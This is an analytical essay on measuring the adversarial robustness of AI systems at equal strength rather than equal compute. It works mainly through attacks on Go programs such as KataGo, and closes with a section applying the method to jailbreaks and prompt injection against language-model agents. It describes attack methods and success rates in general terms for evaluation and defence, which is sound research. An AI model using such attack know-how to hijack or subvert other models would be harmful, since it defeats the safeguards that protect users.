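Tseng and colleagues rate the vision transformer at 65,536 visits and the December 2023 KataGo network at 64 visits almost equally, at 3,974 and 3,951. They also attacked both programs, so their results allow a rough comparison at equal strength.

### The vision transformer against KataGo

At 65,536 visits, the transformer loses 78% of its games to an adversary that trained against it. At the same number of visits, KataGo loses 27% to the continuous adversary and 35% to the big one. Under the best attack on each system, KataGo's loss rate is 43 percentage points lower at equal visits.

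The equal-strength comparison needs KataGo's loss rate at 64 visits, but neither Tseng and colleagues nor *Positional adversarial training* gives that number. Tseng and colleagues do plot win-rate curves that start at a single visit. The closest printed number is for 512 visits, where the gift and continuous adversaries each win 91% of games. Adversaries generally win more as the victim searches less, so KataGo probably loses at least 91% of games at 64 visits.

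If KataGo is the new system and the transformer the old one, the identity from earlier gives

$$91 - 78 = (35 - 78) + (91 - 35) = -43 + 56 = +13$$

KataGo is 43 points better at equal visits but seems to be at least 13 points worse at equal strength.

The gift adversary's training gives some indirect support for a high loss rate at 64 visits. Training repeatedly doubled KataGo's visits, from 8 to 512, normally only after the adversary had won about 75% of recent games. The adversary therefore probably won most of its training games at 64 visits, long before it was fully trained. This is weak evidence, because adversaries often did better in training than in evaluation, and at least one increase in this run came too early.

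The result is similar for the May 2024 KataGo network. Its estimated rating at 64 visits is 3,967, only 7 points below the transformer's. The big adversary beats the KataGo network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits and 75% at 4,096. Extending that line down to 64 visits gives about 92%, though the nearest measurement, at 4,096 visits, is six doublings away.

The gift adversary's win rate may not keep rising as search falls, because KataGo chooses the losing move only when it does some search. The continuous adversary's cyclic attack doesn't require KataGo to search, and it also wins 91% of games at 512 visits.

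### How far to trust the reversal

The two programs faced different attacks. The transformer's adversary started from the original cyclic adversary and had 409 more GPU-days of training. The continuous adversary had 1,098 GPU-days of fine-tuning and the gift adversary 1,697, so the attacks on KataGo had about three to four times as much. (The figure of 409 assumes efficient settings. The actual run took 711.)

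If the totals include the training each adversary inherited, they become 2,632 GPU-days for the transformer's adversary, 1,865 for the gift adversary and 4,476 for the continuous adversary. The budgets are unequal either way, and it isn't obvious which program got the harder test.

KataGo also faced more adversaries. Two trained against the December network or its recent predecessors, and several others played it afterwards. Only one adversary trained against the transformer, which used at most 2,048 visits during that training and 32 times as many when they later played. Someone who gave the transformer as much attention as KataGo has received might well find an attack that wins more than 78% of games.

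Attacks by hand provide some evidence against the reversal. *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. He built a loose square group by move 56, and the transformer surrounded it. He then gave his outer groups plenty of liberties so that the transformer would have to detect the danger early. By move 208, it could no longer save its stones.

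Tseng and colleagues describe this as the easiest of the attacks Pelrine reproduced, which included the gift attack against KataGo without search. The transformer was using 64 search threads, which weakens it a little, and no one reports Pelrine trying a cyclic attack on KataGo at 64 visits. Still, if KataGo were much easier to exploit at this level, a human attacker would probably find it easier too.

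The transformer needs 1,024 times as many visits as KataGo, so it would use far more compute even if each of its visits took half as much. An operator limited to 64 visits could not run the transformer at this strength. The transformer gains 111 rating points per doubling of visits at the top of its range, and at that rate it would be about 1,100 points weaker with 64 visits. The comparison is a good test of the method, but hardly anyone faces this choice in practice.

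### Plotting attack success against strength

A rating of about 3,970 is convenient for this comparison because both programs have a measured rating near it. The answer can change with the rating chosen, so it is better to compare the systems over a range of ratings.

To do this, the tester runs each system at several search budgets and measures its rating and attack success rate at each one. Every budget becomes a point on a graph, with strength on the horizontal axis and attack success on the vertical axis. If *c<sub>i</sub>*(*s*) is system *i*'s threshold compute for strength *s*, its curve is

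$$A_i(s) = V_i(c_i(s))$$

The vertical gap between two curves at a given strength level is the equal-strength result for that level. If each point is labelled with its visit count, readers can also see the equal-compute results by comparing points with the same label.

On such a graph, the transformer would have one usable point, at a rating of 3,974 and a loss rate of 78%. If KataGo gains as much from each doubling of visits as the 2022 network did, its rating is about 4,670 with 512 visits, where it loses 91% of games, and about 5,300 with 4,096 visits, where it loses 65%. By this estimate, KataGo still loses more often than the transformer when it is roughly 700 points stronger.

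If we interpolate between those two KataGo points, the continuous adversary's win rate falls to 78% at about 1,850 visits, where KataGo's rating would be around 5,060. Someone who replaced the transformer with KataGo at this break-even budget would lose about as many attacked games as before, but with a program over 1,000 points stronger and a thirty-fifth of the visits. (This assumes that the gift attack, which fades sharply after 1,024 visits, wins less than 78% of games at 1,850.) They would be worse off only if they used fewer visits than this.

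Graphs like this also give every system the same baseline: the log-odds that a fixed copy of the victim wins fall by 0.58 for each 100 Elo points the victim gains. If a doubling of visits adds about 200 points, the atari adversary's log-odds fall by about 0.8 per 100 points and the ninth iterated adversary's by less than 0.1. Testers can compare these figures between a network that gains 240 points per doubling and one that gains 111, which they can't do with slopes per doubling.

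### Vulnerability that grows with training

Programs also get stronger through training, and in that case the relationship between strength and vulnerability can run in the opposite direction. Tseng and colleagues saved copies of the vision transformer at many stages of its training, and did the same for a control program, a small convolutional network of the older KataGo type trained in the same way. They then plotted each copy's strength at 256 visits against the original cyclic adversary's win rate.

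Both programs became stronger and more vulnerable with more training. The vulnerability appeared early and showed no sign of going away. It dropped whenever the researchers switched to a larger transformer, which started from random weights, but soon returned as the new network learned from the old one's games.

The control became vulnerable at a lower strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues suggest that transformers may be "marginally more robust" against cyclic attacks at a given strength. This equal-strength comparison is fairly good in some ways, because the control was about as strong as the middle-sized transformer by the end of training, both had learned from self-play, and the same adversary played both.

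Using the same adversary throughout is also the main problem with this comparison. The adversary learned to beat a convolutional KataGo network. The control is convolutional too, so its weaknesses may simply be more like that network's. Training a fresh adversary against each saved copy would settle this, but would take far more compute.

The same problem affects the finding that vulnerability grows with strength. Stronger copies may play more like KataGo and so lose more often to an attack designed for it. If so, a new adversary designed for the weaker copies might have beaten them just as often.

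A smaller problem is that one of the two graphs pairs strength at 256 visits with the adversary's win rate at one visit, and nobody running the program would get both at once. The other graph correctly uses 256 visits for both, but its vertical scale stops at 20%, so the programs differ by only a modest number of percentage points.

Two systems can reach the same rating through different amounts of search and training. In these results, extra search made a fixed network harder to exploit, while extra training made the networks easier to exploit, at least for this adversary. A graph of vulnerability against strength should therefore state whether the tester varied search or training.

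### Adding up the errors

An attack success rate measured at the matched level is uncertain because the number of attacked games is limited, the threshold is estimated, and the adversary's training is partly random.

The error from playing a limited number of games is the easiest to calculate. Tseng and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution and so remain valid near 0% and 100%. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the fine-tuned cyclic adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 KataGo network, which gives a 95% interval of 42% to 52%. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 games, which gives a much wider interval of 7% to 33%.

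An error in the threshold means that the tester attacks the system at slightly the wrong budget. If *w* is the attack success rate, *β* its slope in log-odds per doubling, and *δ* the threshold error in doublings, the resulting error in the rate is about

$$w(1-w) \times |\beta| \times \delta$$

A threshold error of 0.2 doublings shifts a 50% success rate by 0.25 × 0.23 × 0.2, or about 1 point, at the original cyclic adversary's slope of −0.23. At a slope of −1.5, the same error shifts the rate by nearly 8 points. A tester should therefore check how steep the attack curve is before running more rating games.

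Differences between training runs are much harder to estimate, because few people have the resources to repeat an attack. The win rates of 4%, 5% and 59% against the ninth iterated victim probably vary more than those from runs with the same setup would, because the adversaries started from different points and used different amounts of compute.

If the errors are independent and there is one attack run per system, their variances add:

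$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{w(1-w)}{n} + \left[\,w(1-w)\,\beta\,\sigma_c\,\right]^2 + \sigma_{\text{run}}^2$$

Here *n* is the number of attacked games, *σ<sub>c</sub>* is the standard error of the threshold in doublings, and *σ*<sub>run</sub> is the standard deviation between training runs. Suppose the rate is 50%, the tester plays 400 games, *σ<sub>c</sub>* is 0.2, and *σ*<sub>run</sub> is 10 points (an invented figure). The total standard error is then 10.4 points with the shallow slope and 12.7 points with the steep one.

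Playing 4,000 games instead of 400 would reduce the first of those totals only from 10.4 to 10.1, so the compute would be better used on another adversary. The standard error of the difference between two such systems is about 1.4 times as large, or nearly 15 points, so a tester with one run per system would struggle to establish even a 20-point regression.

Extra runs can inflate the measured win rate, because the tester selects the best adversary. Suppose five adversaries would each win 50% of games in the long run, and each plays 100 test games. The highest of the five scores will be about 56% on average, through luck alone. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the best adversary on one set of games and reporting its win rate on a new set.

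The resampling used to compute the thresholds' intervals can also estimate the total error if each repetition resamples the training runs, picks the best one and resamples its games. But resampling can't produce an adversary better than the best one already trained, so the interval covers only known attacks.

For the transformer and KataGo, the threshold adds very little error to the comparison. If each rating is off by 40 points, the gap between them is off by about 57, which is a quarter of a doubling for KataGo. When KataGo's loss rate is near 91%, that changes it by about 1 percentage point with a slope of −0.56 and 3 percentage points with a slope of −1.5. The transformer's rating at 32,768 visits is 3,877 on the researchers' website and 3,863 in their paper, a difference of 14 points, which is less than the 40 points assumed here.

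If both rates came from 400 games, sampling error in the 13-point difference would be about 5 points either way. The adversaries are a larger source of uncertainty. With run-to-run variation of 10 points, 13 points is less than one standard error of the difference. It seems fairly safe to conclude that KataGo's 43-point advantage disappears at equal strength, but it is much less certain that KataGo is easier to exploit than the transformer at that level.

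### A card game with closely matched players

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) tested players of similar strength with the same attack. The game was *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game for AI competitions in which each player's hand and deck are hidden. The champion program, ByteRL, picks its moves directly from a neural network, without search.

Rubin's program adds search to a network that learned by imitation. It lists possible plans for its whole turn, samples hands and decks the opponent might have, simulates one reply in each case, and chooses the plan with the best average result. In the strictest official test, it beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games. The same network without search won 26.8%, so the program gets much of its strength from computation during the game.

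To measure exploitability, Rubin trained an attacker against a frozen copy of each program for 250 rounds of reinforcement learning and averaged the attacker's last five test results.

| Program under attack | Win rate against ByteRL | Attacker's final win rate | Attacker's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | about 50% | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 sampled worlds | 50.5% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
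| Search with 64 sampled worlds | 56.6% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

The first two programs look equally strong, but the trained attacker's win rates against them differ by 28 points. A head-to-head match would not have revealed this difference.

But the programs are less closely matched in strength than they appear in the table. The programs under attack knew the opponent's deck list, while the one that scored 50.5% assumed nothing about it and sampled 64 worlds instead of 16, so Rubin warns against comparing across the columns. With the deck list, the search program beat ByteRL in 59.6% of games, a lead of about 67 Elo points. If a 67-point gain reduced the attacker's odds as much as an ordinary opponent's, ByteRL's 90% would fall to 86%. Extra strength could therefore plausibly explain about 4 of the 28 percentage points.

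Each program also faced only one attack run. The program lost 7 percentage points more often when it sampled 64 worlds than when it sampled 16, and single runs can't show whether that difference is real or luck. If the standard deviation between runs were 10 points, a gap of 28 would be about two standard errors. The figure for ByteRL is more reliable, since an earlier team's attack reached almost the same final win rate, 90.4%. Both search programs also did better than ByteRL throughout training. The direction of the result is probably right, but its size could easily be off by 10 points or more.

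As in Go, the program that relied more on search seems to have been harder to exploit than an equally strong program that relied more on its network. This would be expected if search corrects some mistakes that ordinary opponents rarely expose, but the two comparisons have too many other differences to establish a general rule. The version of Rubin's program that won the official test searched more than either of the versions that were attacked, and nobody has measured how exploitable it is.

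### What to report

A reader should be able to work out both comparisons from the published figures and see how hard each attack was. The table lists the minimum to publish, filled in for the Go example.

| Report for each system | Vision transformer | KataGo, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, and the pool it comes from | 3,974, against KataGo networks | 3,951, against KataGo networks |
| Visits at that strength, with an interval | 65,536, no interval | 64, no interval |
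| Time or arithmetic per visit | No like-for-like timing | No like-for-like timing |
| Attack success at the matched strength | 78% | No printed figure; 91% at 512 visits |
| Attack success at equal visits | 78% at 65,536 | 35% at 65,536 |
| Games won and played | Percentages only | Percentages only |
| Fresh adversaries | One | Two |
| Fine-tuning compute for each | 409 GPU-days | 1,098 and 1,697 GPU-days |
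| Most victim visits during attack training | 2,048 | 1,024 and 512 |
| Adversary's visits in the test | 600 | 600 |

The most important missing measurement is KataGo's loss rate against the adversaries at 64 visits, which is assumed to be at least 91%. A few hundred games would be enough to measure it, and this would take little work because the adversaries already exist and games at 64 visits need little compute. Testing the transformer against a second adversary would take more work but would probably teach us more.

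Before seeing the results, the tester should also choose a rule for curves that cross. If one system's curve is lower at every level that both systems reach, and the gap is larger than the combined error, that system is more robust over that range. If the curves cross, neither system is more robust overall. The tester should report the strength at which they cross, with an interval, and say which system does better on each side. An average over the whole range would hide the crossing and depend on where the range starts and ends.

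In an invented example, system A loses 60% of attacked games at a rating of 3,800 and 30% at 4,400, while system B loses 50% and 40%. Straight lines fitted to each system's log-odds of losing cross at a rating of about 4,090, where both lose 45%. With 400 games at each of the four measured points, sampling error alone makes the crossing uncertain by about 140 rating points either way, so the tester should report no clear difference between about 3,950 and 4,230. A user who needs a rating of 3,800 should choose B, and one who needs 4,400 should choose A. If the two systems have no level of strength in common, they can't be compared at equal strength, and extending one of the curves until they meet would be guesswork.

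## Separating the effect of a defence from the effect of general training

Even a wide gap in robustness at every level of strength doesn't show what caused the gap. A new version may lose fewer attacked games because of a defence, a better architecture or more training, and developers often change several of these at once. Anyone deciding whether a defence is worth keeping needs to know the cause, though it doesn't matter for choosing which of two systems to run.

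### What changed in KataGo's main run

KataGo's published training log and release notes list other changes to its main run, besides the attack positions, in the year and a half after December 2022.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | First attack positions in self-play |
| January 2023 | Support for a new 18-block architecture, with rewritten training code and slightly less noisy training targets |
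| March 2023 | First 18-block network in the main run, with a much higher learning rate than the other networks |
| June 2023 | First 18-block network with redesigned output heads, the final layers that produce move probabilities and error estimates |
| February 2024 | Positions from the gift and continuous adversaries |

Ordinary training also continued throughout. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the last network without attack positions had used 23,099 GPU-days and the May 2024 network had used 41,511, or 80% more. If the newer network resists an attack better at equal strength, any of these changes could be responsible. Any of them could also explain why the superhuman threshold fell from about 84 visits to 52. According to KataGo's release notes, the new architecture trains faster and learns more effectively, but it is grouped there with "other major improvements in training".

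The continuous adversary provides cleaner evidence. It could beat every 18-block network from March 2023 up to the one at 9,432 million training steps, a span of about 4,500 million steps that includes the change of output heads. The developer then added that adversary's positions to self-play, and its win rate fell sharply within the next 565 million steps. The architecture stayed the same, and ordinary training had not produced such a drop in eight times as many steps, so the new positions very probably caused it. But this is evidence about one fixed adversary, and the big adversary soon found another way to win.

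Another comparison would be to attack two of KataGo's 28-block networks at equal strength, one trained with a new optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes in the network's weights) and one from the main run. A contributor trained the first mostly on KataGo's public data, and the project released it in March 2026. The comparison would come close to isolating the optimizer's effect, though the two networks also differ somewhat in data and training length.

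### Three arms

To isolate the effect of a defence, a developer can train two copies of the same network with the same amount of extra compute, using ordinary training for one and training that includes the defence for the other. The developer then needs to find the threshold compute separately for the original network and each trained copy, and train a new adversary against each with the same attack budget.

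Here is an invented example, in which the level of strength is the original network's rating at 512 visits.

| Arm | Threshold | Attack success at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 512 visits | 60% |
| Extra ordinary training | 256 visits | 66% |
| Extra training with the defence | 384 visits | 45% |

If *A*(*s*) is the attack success rate at strength *s*, the three differences are related by

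$$A_{\text{def}}(s) - A_{\text{orig}}(s) = [A_{\text{ord}}(s) - A_{\text{orig}}(s)] + [A_{\text{def}}(s) - A_{\text{ord}}(s)]$$

which here gives −15 = 6 − 21. The left side is what a user experiences after upgrading and cutting the search to match. The first bracket is the effect of ordinary training, including the search cut it allows. The second is the effect of spending the compute on the defence instead. A developer who tested only the original and defended networks would credit the defence with 15 points when it was worth 21.

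The middle arm also shows how much strength the defence takes away. The defended network needs 1.5 times as many visits as the ordinarily trained network to play equally well, a loss of about 120 Elo points if each doubling of visits is worth 208. Comparing the defended network only with the original would hide this loss, because the defended network is the stronger of the two.

"The same extra compute" can mean the compute used to train the victims, or that plus the compute used to train their adversaries. In the iterated defence that Tseng and colleagues ran, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took about 6,300 more. A control arm with 282 GPU-days of ordinary training would show how the games against adversaries affected the network. A control arm with 6,600 GPU-days, about 30% of the compute used to train the starting network, would show whether the defence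 was a good use of the hardware. The two controls could easily give different results, so it makes sense to say which question the test is meant to answer.

Attack positions are unusual, and a network might benefit from seeing more unusual positions of any kind. KataGo already starts about 14% of its self-play games from special positions that rarely come up otherwise. A fourth arm that replaced the attack positions with an equal number of other rare ones would show whether any benefit is specific to attack positions.

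The extra training takes much less compute than the attacks. In the first round of the iterated defence, the victim's win rate against the original adversary levelled off after 14 GPU-days. Repeating the training matters because two branches can differ by luck alone. Suppose a developer trains three ordinary and three defended networks for 61 GPU-days each, then attacks these six and the original twice each. If each attack uses the big adversary's 293 GPU-days, the训练 and attacks together take about 4,500 GPU-days, or 11% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

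If a developer changes the architecture at the same time as the defence, they need four arms instead of three, with each architecture tested with and without the defence, because a new architecture might learn more from the same attack positions. The vision transformer experiment included part of this comparison. Its convolutional control was also highly vulnerable to the transformer's own adversary, so the transformer's weakness is unlikely to have come from its architecture.

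### A defence that costs strength

The ninth victim of the iterated defence, rated 107 points below its starting network at 4,096 visits, needs about 5,850 visits to catch up. At that budget the ninth adversary's win rate would fall from 59% to about 57%. For an attack that search does more to stop, the adjustment is larger. The atari adversary wins 81% of games at 512 visits. If the defended network is also 107 points behind there, it needs about 730 visits to catch up, and the adversary's win rate would drop to about 66%. (This uses the average slope between 512 and 4,096 visits, so the true drop may be smaller.)

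The original network lost 97% of its games to an adversary with less than a third of the ninth adversary's total training. So at equal strength the defended network did better by about 40 percentage points, even though the attack on it used more compute. We can't be sure how much of this the defence caused without a comparison network given ordinary training instead. But 282 GPU-days is only 1.3% of the compute the original network had already used, so it would be surprising if that much ordinary training made a large difference.

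The cause of the 107-point loss is harder to identify because the researchers changed more than the opponents. They also trained under a single set of rules, turned off handicap games and several other sources of variety, and cut the learning rate to a tenth of KataGo's default after finding that the default caused a large initial drop in strength. Any of these changes could have affected the rating.

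Tseng and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment that helps a little in separating the two effects. They fine-tuned the starting network on ten mixes of data, in which self-play made up 25% to 99%. Shares of 80% or less often made the network much worse against a frozen copy of itself, while shares of 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary. Since the runs differed in their data mix, large amounts of adversary data seem to weaken the network.

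They settled on 90% self-play data, which had seemed to preserve general strength. Games against the adversary were 18% of all games but only about 10% of the data, because the network learns only from its own moves, so these games yield half as much policy data as self-play games. Yet after nine rounds the network was weaker. It may have lost a little strength in each round, or the other settings may have weakened it. Training a network for the same 282 GPU-days with the same settings, but without the adversary, would probably show which explanation is right.

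### ResTNet: more strength and more resistance

Some changes seem to improve both strength and robustness. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the hybrid network that Ju and colleagues tested on 24 recorded games. (Neither Wu is KataGo's developer.) The 19-by-19 version has three transformer blocks spaced among seven convolutional ones, while the control has ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong amateurs, without self-play, so the comparison isolates the effect of the architecture fairly well, though each network was trained only once.

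In the first version of the paper, the hybrid won 56.7% of games against the control, a lead of about 47 Elo points. In the revised version, both networks instead played against four small KataGo networks, with five seconds a move. The control won 53.6% and the hybrid 60.9%, a gap of about 52 Elo points. The time limit matters because transformer blocks run more slowly. Among the six-block networks used for 9-by-9 Go, the best hybrid took 49% longer per evaluation than the convolutional network, and the first version compared those two at 2,000 simulations a move. The hybrid stayed ahead when the revised version switched to equal time.

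Wu and colleagues tested robustness with the original cyclic adversary, which they did not train further against either network. Each network played 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The control lost 70.4% of its games and the hybrid lost 23.9%. Both used tree search, but the paper doesn't give the number of visits they used in these games.

The hybrid did better in all 24 positions, by 3 to 90 percentage points. The paper's margins of error, about 3 points for each network, assume the 720 games are independent. If we treat the 24 positions as the sample, the average advantage is still large, at 46 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 57. The hybrid also predicted more accurately who would own each point on boards with rings, which suggests that it evaluates these positions better.

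An equal-strength test would probably change this result very little. At KataGo's rough rate of 150 to 250 Elo points per doubling of search, the hybrid's 52-point lead would let it use 13 to 21% less search at equal strength. Even if that reduction raised its loss rate as steeply as less search raises the ninth victim's against the atari adversary, the rate would go from 24% to no more than about 35%, half the control's rate.

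The results depend much more on the adversary. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but it lost 78% to a version trained against it, even when the transformer used 128 times as much search. Wu and colleagues say they don't know whether the hybrid can resist other types of attack.

Starting every game with a ring on the board also skips the stage in which the adversary must get its opponent to build one. A network that evaluates rings correctly might still build them more often than one that misjudges them. A newly trained adversary playing from an empty board would test both how often a network builds rings and how well it evaluates them.

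### Effective robustness

Image-classification researchers faced a similar problem, because more accurate models usually do better on difficult test sets too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) took 204 models trained to recognise objects in photographs and compared their accuracy on the standard ImageNet test with their accuracy on tests that researchers had collected differently. For models with no special defence, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on the other tests almost perfectly in some cases.

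They therefore defined a model's *effective robustness* as its accuracy beyond what this trend predicts. If acc<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on the standard test and acc<sub>2</sub> accuracy on the other one, then

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where *β* is the trend fitted to ordinary models, as a straight line on the log-odds scale. In one of their examples, model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the other, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose the trend predicts 70% for a model like A and 82% for one like B. Then A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B of −6, although B is more accurate on both tests.

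They also defined *relative robustness*, the change in acc<sub>2</sub> when someone adds a defence to a model. A useful defence should improve both effective and relative robustness, because a model can be above the trend and still have a lower acc<sub>2</sub> than it had without the defence. This happened with models trained to withstand tiny changes to pixels. On a test using neighbouring video frames, their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the versions built on ResNet-50, a common network design, averaged −8.5 points. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) makes the same distinction and gives an example of an effectively robust model with low accuracy on the shifted test.

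Relative robustness is close to the equal-compute comparison, and effective robustness is close to the equal-strength one. The trend line adds an estimate of what ordinary training would have achieved, much as the middle arm does. Using it requires many ordinary systems, but no new control run for each defence. This is easy for image models, which take little compute to test. In Go, training a fresh adversary against each of twenty networks would take nearly 6,000 GPU-days, at 293 GPU-days per adversary.

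The comparison also needs a stable trend. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that, for many pairs of tests, accuracy on one followed a nearly straight line when plotted against accuracy on the other. Changing the size of the model, the amount of data or the length of training moved models along the line but not off it. Tissue images were one exception. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals they had trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

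Go seems to be another exception, because more search lowers vulnerability while more training raised it, at least against the original adversary. Whether a defended network is above or below the trend line would then depend on whether the tester fitted that line by varying search or training.

A fixed adversary might also bend the line. Taori and colleagues included a test made up of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored near chance on this test, but among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with standard accuracy, so Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines. An adversary trained against a particular Go network could produce a similar kink around networks like that one.

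Later work also questions the reference test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) plots the results of models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr, against a standard test from each source. A model trained on Flickr photographs may do worse on ImageNet's test than its general skill would suggest. The trend then predicts too low a score for it on the shifted test, and the model looks robust only because the reference test suited the other models better. Ratings from a pool of KataGo networks could similarly understate the general strength of an unrelated Go program and make it look more robust than it is.

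Nobody fully understands why the trends exist. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) attributes them to similarity between models, but does not explain why the models are similar. It speculates that CLIP, an image model trained with text captions, can deviate from the trend because it is unlike earlier models. If so, a large effective robustness may indicate that a model is different, but not which difference matters.

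### Can a tester hold strength fixed?

Taori and colleagues describe standard accuracy as a confounder, which is something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Age is a confounder in a study where older patients get a drug more often and are also sicker. Adjusting for a confounder removes a bias. But strength is partly a result of training, which is the treatment here, and adjusting for a result of the treatment can create a bias where there was none.

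A simple model shows how. Let *D* be 1 for networks with the new training and 0 for the others, *x* the number of doublings of search, and *u* the luck of a particular training run, in Elo points. Suppose strength *S* and the adversary's log-odds of winning *Y* are, apart from constants,

$$S = aD + bx + u \qquad\qquad Y = dD - ex - gu$$

The new training adds *a* points of strength and directly changes the log-odds of a successful attack by *d*. Each doubling of search adds *b* points and lowers the log-odds by *e*. A run that turns out stronger by luck also has lower log-odds, by *g* for each extra point of strength.

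Now imagine that a tester runs many networks with the same search and compares those that happen to have the same rating. The networks with the new training have an advantage of *a*, so if their ratings are no higher, their luck must have been worse by *a*. The tester will measure a difference in log-odds of

$$d + ga$$

If *d* = 0, the new training has no direct effect on vulnerability. With *a* = 100 and *g* = 0.005, the measured difference is still +0.5, so an attack success rate of 50% appears to rise to 62%. That increase comes entirely from comparing unlucky networks with luckier ones.

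The equal-strength comparison in Go doesn't pick out networks in this way. The tester keeps every network and changes its search until it reaches the level. Luck is then the same on average in both groups, and the new networks simply get *a*/*b* fewer doublings of search. The difference becomes

$$d + \frac{ea}{b}$$

If doubling the search adds 200 points and lowers the log-odds by 0.2, this change is +0.1, and the rate rises from 50% to about 52%. Unlike the previous increase, this one is real, because anyone who installs the new network and cuts the search by half a doubling will lose those extra games. So the reply to the objection is right that choosing the search budget is an intervention and doesn't introduce the bias that comes from selecting networks by their strength.

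But it doesn't make the result a measure of the direct effect of training. The equal-strength comparison still shows a regression when *d* is zero, because it includes the effect of the reduced search. To separate that effect from the direct effect of training, the tester also needs the equal-compute result.

Matching the networks' strength by changing their search does not make up for a poor comparison of training methods. Chance differences between training runs average out only over several runs of each method, and KataGo has one main run. If the old network benefited from chance and the new one didn't, changing their search won't remove that difference. A causal claim about the defence depends on comparing the three arms over repeated training runs.

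Small decisions can also reintroduce selection. A tester might drop networks that never reach the target strength with the compute available, which leaves only the luckier ones, or choose among saved copies of a network by how well each resists attack. Tseng and colleagues chose their victims by hand, mainly for their win rate against the latest adversary. This was sensible for building a defence, and the fresh adversaries they trained afterwards partly protect the final result from selection effects. But a comparison with ordinary training would need either an equally wide choice among saved copies in the ordinary-training arm or a rule that picks the last copy in both arms.

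The most serious difficulty is that nobody can set strength directly. A tester can weaken the stronger network to match the other by reducing its search, using an earlier copy from the same training run, or making it occasionally play a random move. These methods may affect vulnerability differently. An earlier copy may be less vulnerable, while a copy with less search is usually more vulnerable. Two testers could both match the networks at a rating of 3,900 and reach opposite conclusions about which is more vulnerable.

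This hardly matters to users, because search is the setting they change. But a tester who wants to know what the network learned from the defence should equalise the networks' strength in at least two ways. If the defended network does better each time, the conclusion doesn't depend on how the tester equalised strength. If the results disagree, the tester can still advise people who plan to cut their search, but shouldn't claim that the defence makes the network more robust for its strength in general.

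## Applying the comparison to language models and agents

Users of language models can also cut computation. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers let users choose how much reasoning the model does, often with settings such as low, medium and high. More reasoning usually gives better answers but costs more. If a new model does as well at medium as the old one did at high, its users have the same reason to lower the setting as KataGo's users have to reduce search.

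| Go | Language models and agents |
|---|---|
| Elo rating | Score on a stated set of tasks |
| Visits | Reasoning effort, counted in tokens (words or parts of words) or in cost per task |
| Threshold compute | Lowest cost per task at which the model reaches a stated score |
| Adversary | A person or program that writes inputs to make the model break its rules |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that succeed, or share of scenarios with at least one success |

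Attackers mostly use two methods. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for somebody else. Injections matter most for *agents*, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

Thresholds for language models and agents change quickly. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Google's Gemini 4 Neon about level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. A company that switched from Fable to Neon to save money would still need a separate test to find out whether the cheaper agent is easier to hijack.

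### Why a matched score is harder to find

A Go program's strength fits fairly well on one scale, but a language model has many skills that don't all improve together. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, and on Toolathlon, which covers workflows across software applications. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 both scored 32.0 on the Toolathlon tasks, but they scored 84.0 and 40.0 respectively on APEX-Agents. A tester who matched these two models on Toolathlon would be comparing models with very unequal strength at office work, so the tasks used for matching should resemble what users do.

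Effort settings are also coarse. A Go tester can ask for 71 visits, but if a model completes 66% of tasks at low effort and 74% at medium, no setting gives 70%. Assigning each task to low or medium at random, with equal odds, gives 70% on average, but an attacker who can keep trying will sometimes land on the weaker setting. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack works 20% of the time at low effort and 2% at medium, with independent attempts. At least one of ten attempts then succeeds 89% of the time at low effort and 18% at medium. The mixture gives 69%, well above the midpoint of 54%.

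The names of reasoning settings are a poor guide to how much compute a model uses. *RedPhys* (2026), a study of attacks on models that interpret images of the physical world, ran the small model Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning set to off, medium and high. The model's output averaged 76, 1,958 and 2,080 tokens respectively, so "high" used only 6% more tokens than "medium". A tester should record the tokens or money spent along with the setting.

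Contamination is another problem. If benchmark tasks or their solutions have leaked into the training data, the model's score rises without any gain in skill, and the tester will set the model's effort too low. Attacks can leak into the training data too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The browser tests in the card use 129 environments that Anthropic keeps out of training.

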